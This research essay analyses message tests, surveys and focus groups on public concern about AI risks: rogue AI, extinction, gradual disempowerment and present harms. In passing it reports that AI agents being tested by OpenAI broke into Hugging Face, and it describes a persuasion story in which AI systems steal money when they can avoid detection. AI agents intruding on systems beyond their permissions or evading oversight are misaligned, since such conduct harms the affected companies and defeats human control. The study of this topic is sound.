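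Much of the original distraction argument was about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks part of it into two steps: talk of extinction brings hype and investment, and these draw effort away from current harms. The paper questions both steps and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush of development made people worry about extinction. Whichever account is correct, ratings by newspaper readers are not evidence about where investors put their money.

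*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that accounts of AI risk constrain what governments decide and do. A minister can act on such an account even if public opinion doesn't change, so measuring public opinion doesn't show how the account affects government.

Narayanan praised the paper but said he had given up the distraction argument more than a year before it came out, so his change of mind isn't evidence that the experiments are persuasive. According to the blog post, talk of present harms has hurt warnings about extinction in Washington, and not the reverse, because officials came to associate the word "safety" with AI ethics campaigns and so became less willing to listen to those warnings.

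Another commenter pointed out that even if warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, news about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's design can test this because one group read only about immediate risks and then rated catastrophic risks too, but they don't discuss the result in the article's text.

No other team appears to have published a direct replication or formal critique of Hoes and Gilardi's study by October 2026. Their data and code are in a public archive at Harvard. Without running a new experiment, researchers could probably use these to check whether the headlines affected views on bias differently from views on job losses, or whether British and American participants reacted differently. Testing the effect on views about drift or correlated error would require new participants and new questions.

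## Message tests by campaign groups and pollsters

Campaigners who want laws on AI have a more practical question than Hoes and Gilardi had, which is what warning will get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. To find out, they run message tests, in which people respond to different wordings or themes, and then use whichever did best.

The groups that run these tests are open about their purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. A press release for its survey report, *On the Razor's Edge*, advertises five groups of people "primed for civic action". In its funding request *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, asked for $52,750, a quarter of it to recruit participants. People outside the safety movement do similar work. *Persuasion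 with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo on "winning the AI argument" in Britain, draws on surveys of the public, members of parliament and technology professionals.

This purpose limits what others can learn from the results. If a message about children beats one about extinction, a campaigner can use it without knowing whether people responded to the subject, the wording or that week's news. Someone studying rogue-AI framing would need to know which, and would have to change one at a time. Campaigners also care most about action, and a message can worry people a lot without making them act.

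### Choosing the best and worst of four

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know which of 18 short messages they had written would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages were similar in length and covered six themes, with three messages on each.

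The survey used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,500 times in the whole survey.

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times in 3,500 appearances, it would score 0.2. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero. This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message out of ten, because many people would give most of them an eight.

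| Theme | Result | Groups that responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Over-65s |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Women and over-65s |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | Ages 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst, mainly because of one message | Ages 35–44 |
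| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18–24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The theme's other two messages averaged about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so unlucky wording could also have hurt the result for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think wording is unlikely to explain much, because the messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased.

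Their own focus groups raise a doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Survey respondents chose messages about jobs as the most likely to make them act, but they were only predicting what they would do, and many people don't expect to act politically on that subject.

### What a forced choice can't show

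Every question produces one best message and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Some will be below zero even if every message makes people more worried.

A low score doesn't show that extinction messages lower people's concern about AI, because the ranking only compares messages with one another. For example, if a jobs message on its own raised concern by nine points out of 100, an extinction message would lose to it nearly every time, whether it raised concern by three points or lowered it by three. The published ranking would look identical in both cases. Measuring the effect of extinction messages would have required some people to read only about extinction and others to read nothing, but each respondent in this survey saw every theme about ten times.

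The ranking also doesn't show whether messages about extinction crowd out concern about present harms, because nobody rated their concern about jobs before and after reading one. When Hoes and Gilardi ran a similar test, average concern about present harms hardly changed.

Rankings also depend on which harms are included. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Damage to the environment came top with an index score of 100, while jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

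Messages about extinction did badly in both countries. The British trial is the better evidence because it randomly assigned people to messages about different harms. Jobs came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain, and the environment wasn't one of the six American themes. British and American opinion may differ, but a different theme might also have come first in America if the test had included power bills and water use.

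The six themes also left out gradual disempowerment, drift and correlated error. Jobs and inequality come closest to gradual disempowerment, but a worker can lose a job in a society that still controls its institutions. Leaving out gradual disempowerment is unfortunate because some people in Seismic's focus groups were already talking about something similar. The group labeled "Tech-Positive Urbanites", mostly educated office workers who use AI a lot, described AI as part of a wider loss of control. Respondents in general saw technological change as something that happens to them.

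However, they still found a villain. A participant from Illinois blamed "the rich people, or the tech bros", who see only dollar signs. If people hear about a slow loss of influence and immediately blame someone greedy, campaigners may easily raise alarm about failures that have no villain but struggle to stop people from supplying one.

### Three explanations for the weak score

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail.

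One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their self-esteem and their worldview, often by dismissing whatever reminded them. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then lose it.

Most people also badly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger after ten years. A scenario in which AI systems build ever better AI systems may therefore seem unrealistic even to someone who follows each step.

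The remaining explanation is that people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves (the self-reference effect), and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also think that the killer robots and heroes of films like *Terminator* make the danger seem less fit for serious policy debate. They share this worry with Piper but didn't test it.

The researchers admit that they inferred all three explanations from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Their survey provided none, because it didn't measure whether respondents thought about death, growth or their own lives.

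Some of the results fit the explanation about death poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though these weapons also kill people in enormous numbers. Children was one of the strongest themes, even though focus groups discussing it kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. In the experiment with frightening and hopeful articles about AI catastrophe, the frightening one raised perceived risk the most.

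The self-reference effect fits better, and Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain an awkward precedent. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped draw public attention to a danger that could kill everyone. They argue that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many of them remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, people will listen to a warning of mass death when they can connect it to a real event.

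The first barrier should hardly matter for drift and correlated error, because these failures need not kill anyone. The third barrier could be as high as it is for extinction. If five screening systems reject an applicant for the same reason, that applicant has a personal stake in correlated error but will probably never find out.

### When the script had a real break-in

The research firm Engagious had the chance to test a warning about rogue AI that was tied to a real event. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as it appeals to them more or less, so researchers can see which sentences raised or lowered its appeal.

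Both scripts opened with current problems with AI to build trust, then turned to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that such a warning might fail because critics see it as hypocrisy or marketing when it comes from a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster AI. That may explain part of the failure, but liberals could have drawn the same conclusion and mostly didn't.

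For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious removed the three executives and told participants how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

Without being asked, they also started naming films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which lorries attack people. But the new script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which Engagious thinks may have given people a familiar reference point.

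This is roughly what Yglesias recommended, since the script admitted the resemblance and then explained what had really happened. People could think of *Terminator* and still take the danger seriously, which is encouraging for his side. But Engagious introduced a new reason to worry, a new line about science fiction and a new argument about how AI affects people all at once in the second script. The break-in alone may explain the result, or the line about science fiction may have made people more willing to hear about it. Either could even have done some harm that the other outweighed.

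Testing four versions of the script, with only the break-in, only the line about science fiction, both, or neither, would separate the effects of the two elements. A few hundred people per version would probably be enough to detect a large effect. Focus groups are usually much smaller than that, and the summary gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores. If the conservatives who came in August happened to be more open to the argument than those who came in July, the second script would have looked better regardless of its content.

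In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which makes the improvement less important for policy than it sounds. The measures were government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more local say over data centres. If that finding is right, a campaigner could win support for these measures without mentioning a rogue machine.

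The remedies on the list may not fit AI failures that have no villain. Export controls mainly keep chips from foreign rivals, and a vote on a data centre gives residents some influence over one building. Nothing on the list would keep an organisation from becoming too dependent on AI to use the kill switch. Engagious chose these measures before the dial test began, so film imagery in the script can't have led participants to ask for them.

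### Two tests that seem to disagree

Trippenbach and colleagues and Engagious both advise campaigners to open with problems that people already know. Their agreement is weaker than it seems, because Engagious went into its research with that order in mind and wrote both scripts to follow it. It never tested a script that opened with the break-in.

Two message tests appear to contradict each other on whether warnings about AI catastrophe can persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues found that such warnings ranked last in their test, and suggested that a popular movement built around them might be counterproductive. Ten months later, Engagious found that a script could make catastrophe believable to conservatives.

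The format is surely part of the explanation. When people choose among four short messages, there is no room to develop an argument, while a script can tell a story and answer doubts. The tests also had different subjects. The American ranking was about existential risk, while the second Engagious script relied on a break-in by rogue agents, which had not yet happened when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey.

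The message testers might well say that the break-in supports their advice to replace abstract dangers with concrete ones. Fortune (2026) describes it as a "tangible example" of how AI can go rogue, and it had a named victim and a date. Perhaps people responded to those details, and would have responded as strongly to an equally concrete failure that had no machine villain.

There is some reason to hope that AI failures with no villain can draw attention. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) by a member of Social Change Lab discusses Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. His arrest became a rallying point for campaigners against the technology, although no rogue AI was involved. The article's complaint is that such cases stay separate from one another, and that people campaign against the specific harm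 without going on to the larger risks.

The FrameWorks Institute, which advises non-profit groups on how to explain social problems, would probably keep the rogue machine out of the story. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that people tend to see AI as either inevitable progress or an autonomous threat, and that both views hide the part people play in it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* recommends using concrete examples and stressing how people design and run these systems, because that helps the public see that they can influence AI. This advice suits failures with no villain quite well, though it may be less useful to campaigners who want to raise alarm quickly.

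### Andrew Ng's objection

Some people think campaigners shouldn't search for the most effective warning at all. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt was an early critic. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, she argues that AI safety groups use surveys to find the wording that best spreads fear, and adjust it to the audience. In one example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

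In March 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng made the objection more widely known in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out what will turn people against AI. He had read about a British study in which warnings of extinction failed while messages about warfare and the environment did better. He doesn't name the study, but his description fits the Social Change Lab trial. He expects a flood of messages about warfare and the environment, chosen because they work.

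Ng calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and any job loss tragic, but he objects to one-sided claims. He thinks the public already has a much worse view of data centres than the facts justify. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. By his account, oil companies spread exaggerated fears about it, the fears held back construction, and millions of people died early from air pollution from other energy sources. He suggests judging campaigners by whether they hold a consistent position or switch to whatever sways people at the moment.

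The documents from these tests give him some support. Engagious aimed to use people's trust on current problems to introduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they recommend talking to the public about jobs and children instead, hoping the resulting laws will also guard against extinction.

Campaigners have answers to Ng, though they weren't replying to him. The technology founder argues that the public already wants AI regulated and lacks only the organisation that the industry has. By the post's figures, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 meetings with British ministers and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1. The founder wants the public to make the issue impossible to ignore and experts to write the rules, so that public anger doesn't lead to bad laws.

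Trippenbach and colleagues respond more directly to the charge of switching subjects. They say that a scandal about chatbots and suicide can lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophe. The founder cites Molly Russell, a British girl whose death drew attention to harmful posts on Instagram. The debate moved from individual posts to how companies design their platforms, and the Online Safety Act that followed was far broader than the original complaint. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that AI campaigns may not broaden in this way and could stall at age limits for chatbots.

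The campaigners are right that putting a real worry about children ahead of a real worry about extinction isn't dishonest, since everyone who argues in public chooses what to mention first. Industry also looks for messages that work, as Teneo's research shows. But Ng has identified a weakness in the method. A dial or a best-worst score measures how much a message appeals to people, regardless of whether it is true, so an exaggerated claim about data centres can outscore an accurate one.

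### The nearest things to a message without a villain

Choosing messages by their scores can also remove an accurate warning that people don't like, as Engagious may have done between its two rounds. The first script included the claim that AI is making people dumber, which is close to drift, since a skill fades gradually as people stop using it. The claim did poorly because the people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. For the second round, Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

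Whether AI makes people dumber is a separate question. If it did so gradually, the people affected might be the last to notice, and the warning would keep failing tests that rely on their reactions. Participants were much more willing to believe it about children, whose education and development worried them a great deal. Starting with children might be a way to introduce drift to an audience, though nobody seems to have tried this with the wider practices of a hospital or a government office.

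The technology founder thinks some failures with no villain could move people. According to the post, the harms that lead to action are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight, and an algorithm that inadvertently filters women out of job interviews would qualify. This is the founder's opinion about the British trial's results, not a finding of the trial.

A small pilot study by Noah Wilson came closest to testing gradual disempowerment. Wilson wanted to find out how to build a mass movement for AI safety, so he showed four short texts to 25 Americans each. One text reported experts' fears, another explained how an AI might pursue a goal too literally, and a third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth was a story in which companies and governments gradually hand over decisions until AI systems run everything. By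 then, anyone who went back to human control would fall behind their competitors.

After reading, people rated how much the text had changed their concern and their support for regulation. The story scored highest on both. Its average for increased concern was 1.88, compared with 1.24 for the text on literal goals, which scored lowest. For support for regulation, the story averaged 2.04 and the text on literal goals averaged 1.60.

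The differences in concern could easily be due to chance, since differences at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if the four texts were equally effective. If the true differences were as large as those Wilson observed, a study of this size would miss them more than half the time. It would need about 215 people to have an 80% chance of detecting them. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and there was no control group to compare with the 79% who said they had become more concerned.

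The story about gradual disempowerment also has a rogue-AI element, because its AI systems learn to steal money when they can avoid detection. The text about experts' fears describes AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that gradually undermines institutions and human agency, even if no AI schemes. Since two of the four texts contain some gradual disempowerment, comparing them can't isolate its effect.

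No message test published by October 2026 appears to have compared a story about a rogue machine with one about gradual disempowerment that has the same date and severity. A researcher could start with Wilson's story, remove the stealing but keep the ending, and show the original and the edited version to a few hundred people each.

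## What people say they worry about in surveys

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns appeared one at a time in random order, and included dangers close to both rogue AI and gradual disempowerment. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the results.

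Misinformation came first, followed by scams and then by the use of AI for authoritarian control. All three have a human villain. The concerns closest to a rogue machine or a gradual loss of influence came lower:

| Rank | Concern | What respondents read, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that can find and kill targets without meaningful human oversight, raising the danger of lethal force on a large scale |
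| 7 | Ceding control to AI | AIs come to control more and more of society, leaving people with less agency and less say over the future |
| 13 | Superintelligence | A hypothetical AI far surpasses people in every field and gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially in ways that harm humanity |

People reported more worry about slowly handing over control than about a machine cleverer than everyone, though much of the ranking is uncertain. If that difference is real, it should ease the fear that gradual disempowerment is too dull to notice. The top three concerns clearly scored higher than the bottom 12, and AI's own suffering clearly came last. In between, many neighbouring concerns have overlapping 95% intervals, so the one-place gap between weapons and ceding control means little.

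The six-place gap between ceding control and superintelligence is more suggestive, though Travis M. doesn't report testing it directly. The same people rated both concerns, so a test could use the difference between each person's two ratings. If those ratings correlate at 0.48, the average correlation in this survey, the interval for the difference would be about 28% narrower than if separate groups had rated them (√(1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.72).

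The wording may also have produced the gap. Respondents read that superintelligence was "hypothetical" and only "potentially" harmful, but that AI control would leave people with less agency. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that some people answer such questions by rating how bad a danger would be if it happened, while others also consider how likely it seems. The word "hypothetical" gives the second group a reason to choose a lower number.

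Superintelligence is also not quite the same as rogue AI, because the short definition doesn't say whether the machine defies anyone. About half the respondents also read a longer description with two scenarios. In the first, one person uses a superintelligence to control the world. In the second, a machine told to make as much money as possible takes over the planet's resources and lets nobody stop it. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. A separate comparison for superintelligence would have been more useful here, because it would show whether adding a rogue agent made people more or less worried.

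Correlated error was not on the list. The nearest concern, bias and discrimination, came tenth.

### People who worry about one danger tend to worry about the rest

All 120 pairs of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, a method for finding what a person's answers have in common, produced one dominant factor that accounted for about half the variance. These are nearly the same finding, because if all 16 ratings correlated at exactly 0.48, the main factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 of the variance, or 51%.

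Carry-over could produce this pattern, if fear of one AI danger had spread to the others. Temperament could too, since anxious people may worry about everything on a list. Some people may also tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. Because a high number always meant more concern in this survey, their answers can't be distinguished from those of worried people.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tracks American opinion on AI, has evidence against the last explanation. Between February and April 2025, it asked about 2,800 adults to rate statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). A statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, one about problems such as bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and one in favour of speeding up AI development averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one warning tended to agree with the other but reject the call for speed, which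 suggests they weren't simply agreeing with every statement.

Half of these people saw a different version of the statement on bias and privacy, one that ranked such problems above more speculative harms. Agreement with it averaged only 1.0, and people who agreed with it still tended to agree that AI was dangerous. Rethink Priorities concludes that the public worries about both kinds of danger and doesn't share the rivalry between advocates. The result fits what Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines, but the survey has the same gap, since none of its statements described a failure that nobody intends.

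Even a strong positive correlation between concern about rogue AI and concern about gradual disempowerment doesn't rule out crowding out, because correlations compare different people, while crowding out and carry-over are changes within one person. Suppose an anxious person rates their concern about rogue AI at 80 out of 100 and about gradual disempowerment at 78, while a calm person rates theirs at 20 and 22. A film then raises everyone's concern about rogue AI by five points and lowers their concern about gradual disempowerment by five. The anxious person still scores far higher on both, so the correlation remains strong even though the film has crowded out some concern about gradual disempowerment.

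### Hardly anyone blames science fiction for their doubts

In 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reports that 31.2% of a new sample disagreed, and it sorts their explanations into themes, with some explanations able to count under more than one.

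| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The 0.6% in the last row was two people, so about 340 people disagreed. Only about ten of them, less than 1% of everyone surveyed, mentioned science fiction. One wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies".

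Some other answers sound like replies to a film without mentioning one. One respondent rejected "catastrophic fairy tales", and others couldn't see how a machine without emotions or a body would take over. Altogether, at most 14.4% of those who disagreed said that people would control AI or that it lacked the ability or the body to do harm, well below the share who thought other problems mattered more.

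This is the best direct evidence on Piper's worry that film robots make people dismiss the danger, and it suggests that people seldom give those robots as their reason. But people can be wrong about why they hold a view. The CAIS statement also doesn't mention a machine that turns on anyone. If a campaigner had brought up *Terminator* first, more people might have replied that it was only a film.

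The statement's comparisons probably explain part of the most common answer. Many people objected to ranking AI with nuclear war, but they could still favour action on AI. The answers are also three years old. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984, the year of the first *Terminator* film, about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". People who said in 2023 that AI was not yet a threat may have changed their minds.

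### Voters, experts and the duller dangers

Voters in 2023 already took some of the less cinematic dangers of AI seriously. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024).

The item closest to an agentless failure was knowledge deterioration, which resembles drift. According to the summary by Dreksler and colleagues, voters thought it more than 50% likely within a decade or two. They said the same of economic instability, bias, loss of privacy and four other risks. Extinction and the collapse of civilisation were not among these, but voters rated both among the most damaging if they happened. (Neither requires a rogue agent, so they are only rough stand-ins for one.)

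Dreksler and colleagues scored each risk by multiplying voters' average rating of its likelihood by their average rating of its impact. The six highest-scoring risks included knowledge deterioration but not extinction. The method is rough, because a product of two averages can differ from the average of each person's own product. Still, the result suggests that people can regard a catastrophe as the worst outcome and see less dramatic problems as more pressing.

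Voters generally rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Their ratings were higher for mundane risks as well as film-like ones. If films had given the public an exaggerated fear of machines, we might expect the gap to appear mainly on the film-like risks.

Experts may be less calm now. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. The questions differ from those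 of 2023, so the two studies can't show how far expert opinion has moved.

### What people say without a list

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults and let them describe AI's risks in their own words, without a list that might suggest answers. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high. The main reasons this group gave were the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), the accuracy of information (18%), loss of human control (17%), malicious use (11%) and lost jobs (9%) (New Space Economy, 2025).

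The most common worry has no villain. People feared that relying on AI would make everyone lazier and less able to think creatively or critically, which is much like drift. About 15% of all adults gave this answer, compared with about 10% who mentioned loss of control. Decades of films about hostile machines evidently haven't stopped people from worrying about this, although nobody knows how many would have mentioned it without the films.

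This evidence doesn't cover every AI failure without a villain. People mostly described what happens to individuals, rather than to a hospital or tax office that can no longer work without its software. The answers about control are also ambiguous, because someone who fears losing control of AI may be picturing a revolt or a gradual handover. Researchers asked almost 15,000 Germans which AI issues had concerned them most, and the most common ethical concern, whether people can or should control AI, was similarly ambiguous.

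A danger to society may also seem less real to people when they are told it affects them personally, as Engagious found with its line about AI making people dumber. In the survey that Travis M. describes, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. A campaigner who saw Pew's results and told an audience that AI was eroding their minds might therefore not persuade them.

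### Science-fiction fans and everyone else

Many people use science fiction to picture the danger of AI, though it may not be a common reason for doubt. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. They did half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. Fifty students brought up science fiction without being asked, but only 15 said they liked it.

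The researchers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The students easily described bad futures in detail, often drawing on *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but their good futures were vague and seldom went much beyond housework and better health care. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and argue that films have given people ready-made images of disaster but few of a society worth working towards.

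Most students thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it. They typically put the worst outcomes they imagined 100 to 200 years away, which made them seem less urgent. A few became more positive about AI because they found the films too negative, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The researchers also infer from the interviews that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble a film plot, but they don't say how many students did this.

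They also think that vivid but distant risks held the students' attention while nearer problems such as bias and misinformation got less of it, especially before ChatGPT. The interviews can't show that one caused the other. A student asked to describe a very negative future with robots will naturally think of a film, and the interviews included no comparison group that had grown up without such films. In the later interviews, students who had used AI themselves talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions.

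Science fiction can also help people picture an AI failure that has no villain. One student feared that machines would do everything and leave people sitting at home all day "like in WALL-E", the animated film in which humans have become helpless aboard an automated spaceship. The film is quite a good illustration of dependence on systems that do their job, though it also has a disobedient autopilot.

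Earlier studies disagree about whether science-fiction stories frighten people. Some researchers say that crude portrayals of machines turn the public against technology. In a study of British views of biotechnology, Jenny Kitzinger found that most people did not treat films as predictions. Young and Carpenter found that keen science-fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

Comparing fans of rogue-AI films with other people can't show whether the films affect worry about AI, because the two groups differ in more than what they watch. Suppose technology enthusiasts score 40 out of 100 for worry about AI and everyone else scores 60. If 60% of fans but only 30% of non-fans are enthusiasts, fans will average 48 and non-fans 54. The films would seem to reassure people even if they had no effect. If the films raised every fan's worry by six points, both groups would average 54 and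 the films would seem to have no effect. Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they measure it, but they are unlikely to measure every relevant difference.

Non-viewers are also an imperfect comparison group, because the imagery reaches some of them too. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student told the researchers. Others knew about machine takeovers from friends or jokes online. If the imagery reaches almost everybody, comparing viewers with non-viewers will miss most of its effect.

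### Concern that people express only when asked

Most of these figures measure prompted concern, in which an interviewer names a danger and asks how worrying it is. Unprompted concern is what people bring up themselves. Pew's question about AI falls in between, because Pew named the technology but not the danger.

How much worry people report depends heavily on the question. In the October 2025 survey, after reading about a series of dangers, 75% of people had an average score above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). But when Rethink Priorities asked roughly 5,600 adults earlier that year how much they worried about AI in daily life, 19% said not at all and 37% said only a little.

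That daily worry has grown slowly. A randomly chosen American in early 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% means no change. Compared with mid-2024, the chance was only 51%. Attitudes seem to have become more negative since then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

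People rate AI as much less important when they compare it with other issues. In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in June to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, 36% named an economic one. Some of them may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI, but that worry would not show up separately in the total.

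The widest gap appears in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

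That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. About 4% listed AI without expecting extinction, so fear of extinction probably isn't what makes AI important to most of the voters who listed it. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The title's "don't care" is too strong, however, because a voter can care about extinction and still put rent and health care first, especially if they can't see what a politician would do about AI.

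Eileen Yam, who directs research at Pew, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. Pollsters therefore have to word their questions carefully and let people answer "not sure", which about a fifth do on some questions. People without a settled opinion are more likely to be swayed by the wording, and this must be even more true of gradual disempowerment than of AI in general.

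Prompted questions also miss one kind of crowding out. Covid greatly reduced British tweets about the climate but barely changed survey answers about it. Rogue-AI imagery could likewise push ceding control out of people's conversations without lowering its survey score, because the question itself reminds people of it. An open question like Pew's would be a better test of whether people still mention it.

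Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once it happened. Jain's poll closed about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

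## News, search data and policy before and after the AI break-ins of 2026

Jain expected opinion to shift once voters saw the danger's effects, and the summer of 2026 offered a rough test of that prediction. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and similar cases at other developers came to light. Pollsters, search engines and governments already had years of records showing attention to AI, so we can compare attention before and after the break-ins.

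A comparison like this can show that something changed but not why. For example, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. At that pace it would have reached about 77% by the end of September without any break-in. If a September poll had found 74%, the share would have been four points above March, which looks like carry-over, but three points below the trend, which looks like crowding out. Neither reading would be reliable, because the rise could have slowed on its own.

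Most of the records also concern extinction and present harms, so they say little directly about failures that no agent intends.

### Present harms in 2023, indicator by indicator

Public attention to extinction from AI first jumped in the spring of 2023, with the release of GPT-4, the open letter asking for a pause, Hinton's warnings and the CAIS statement. Late that year, a researcher in AI governance checked whether the critics were right that this had cost present harms attention. The researcher worked closer to the extinction camp, and complained that people on both sides asserted an answer without looking for evidence. The check used five indicators:

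| Indicator | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction | One order and one summit |
| Google searches | Interest in most present harms, and in people who campaign about them, held steady or rose | GPT-4 made people curious about AI in general |
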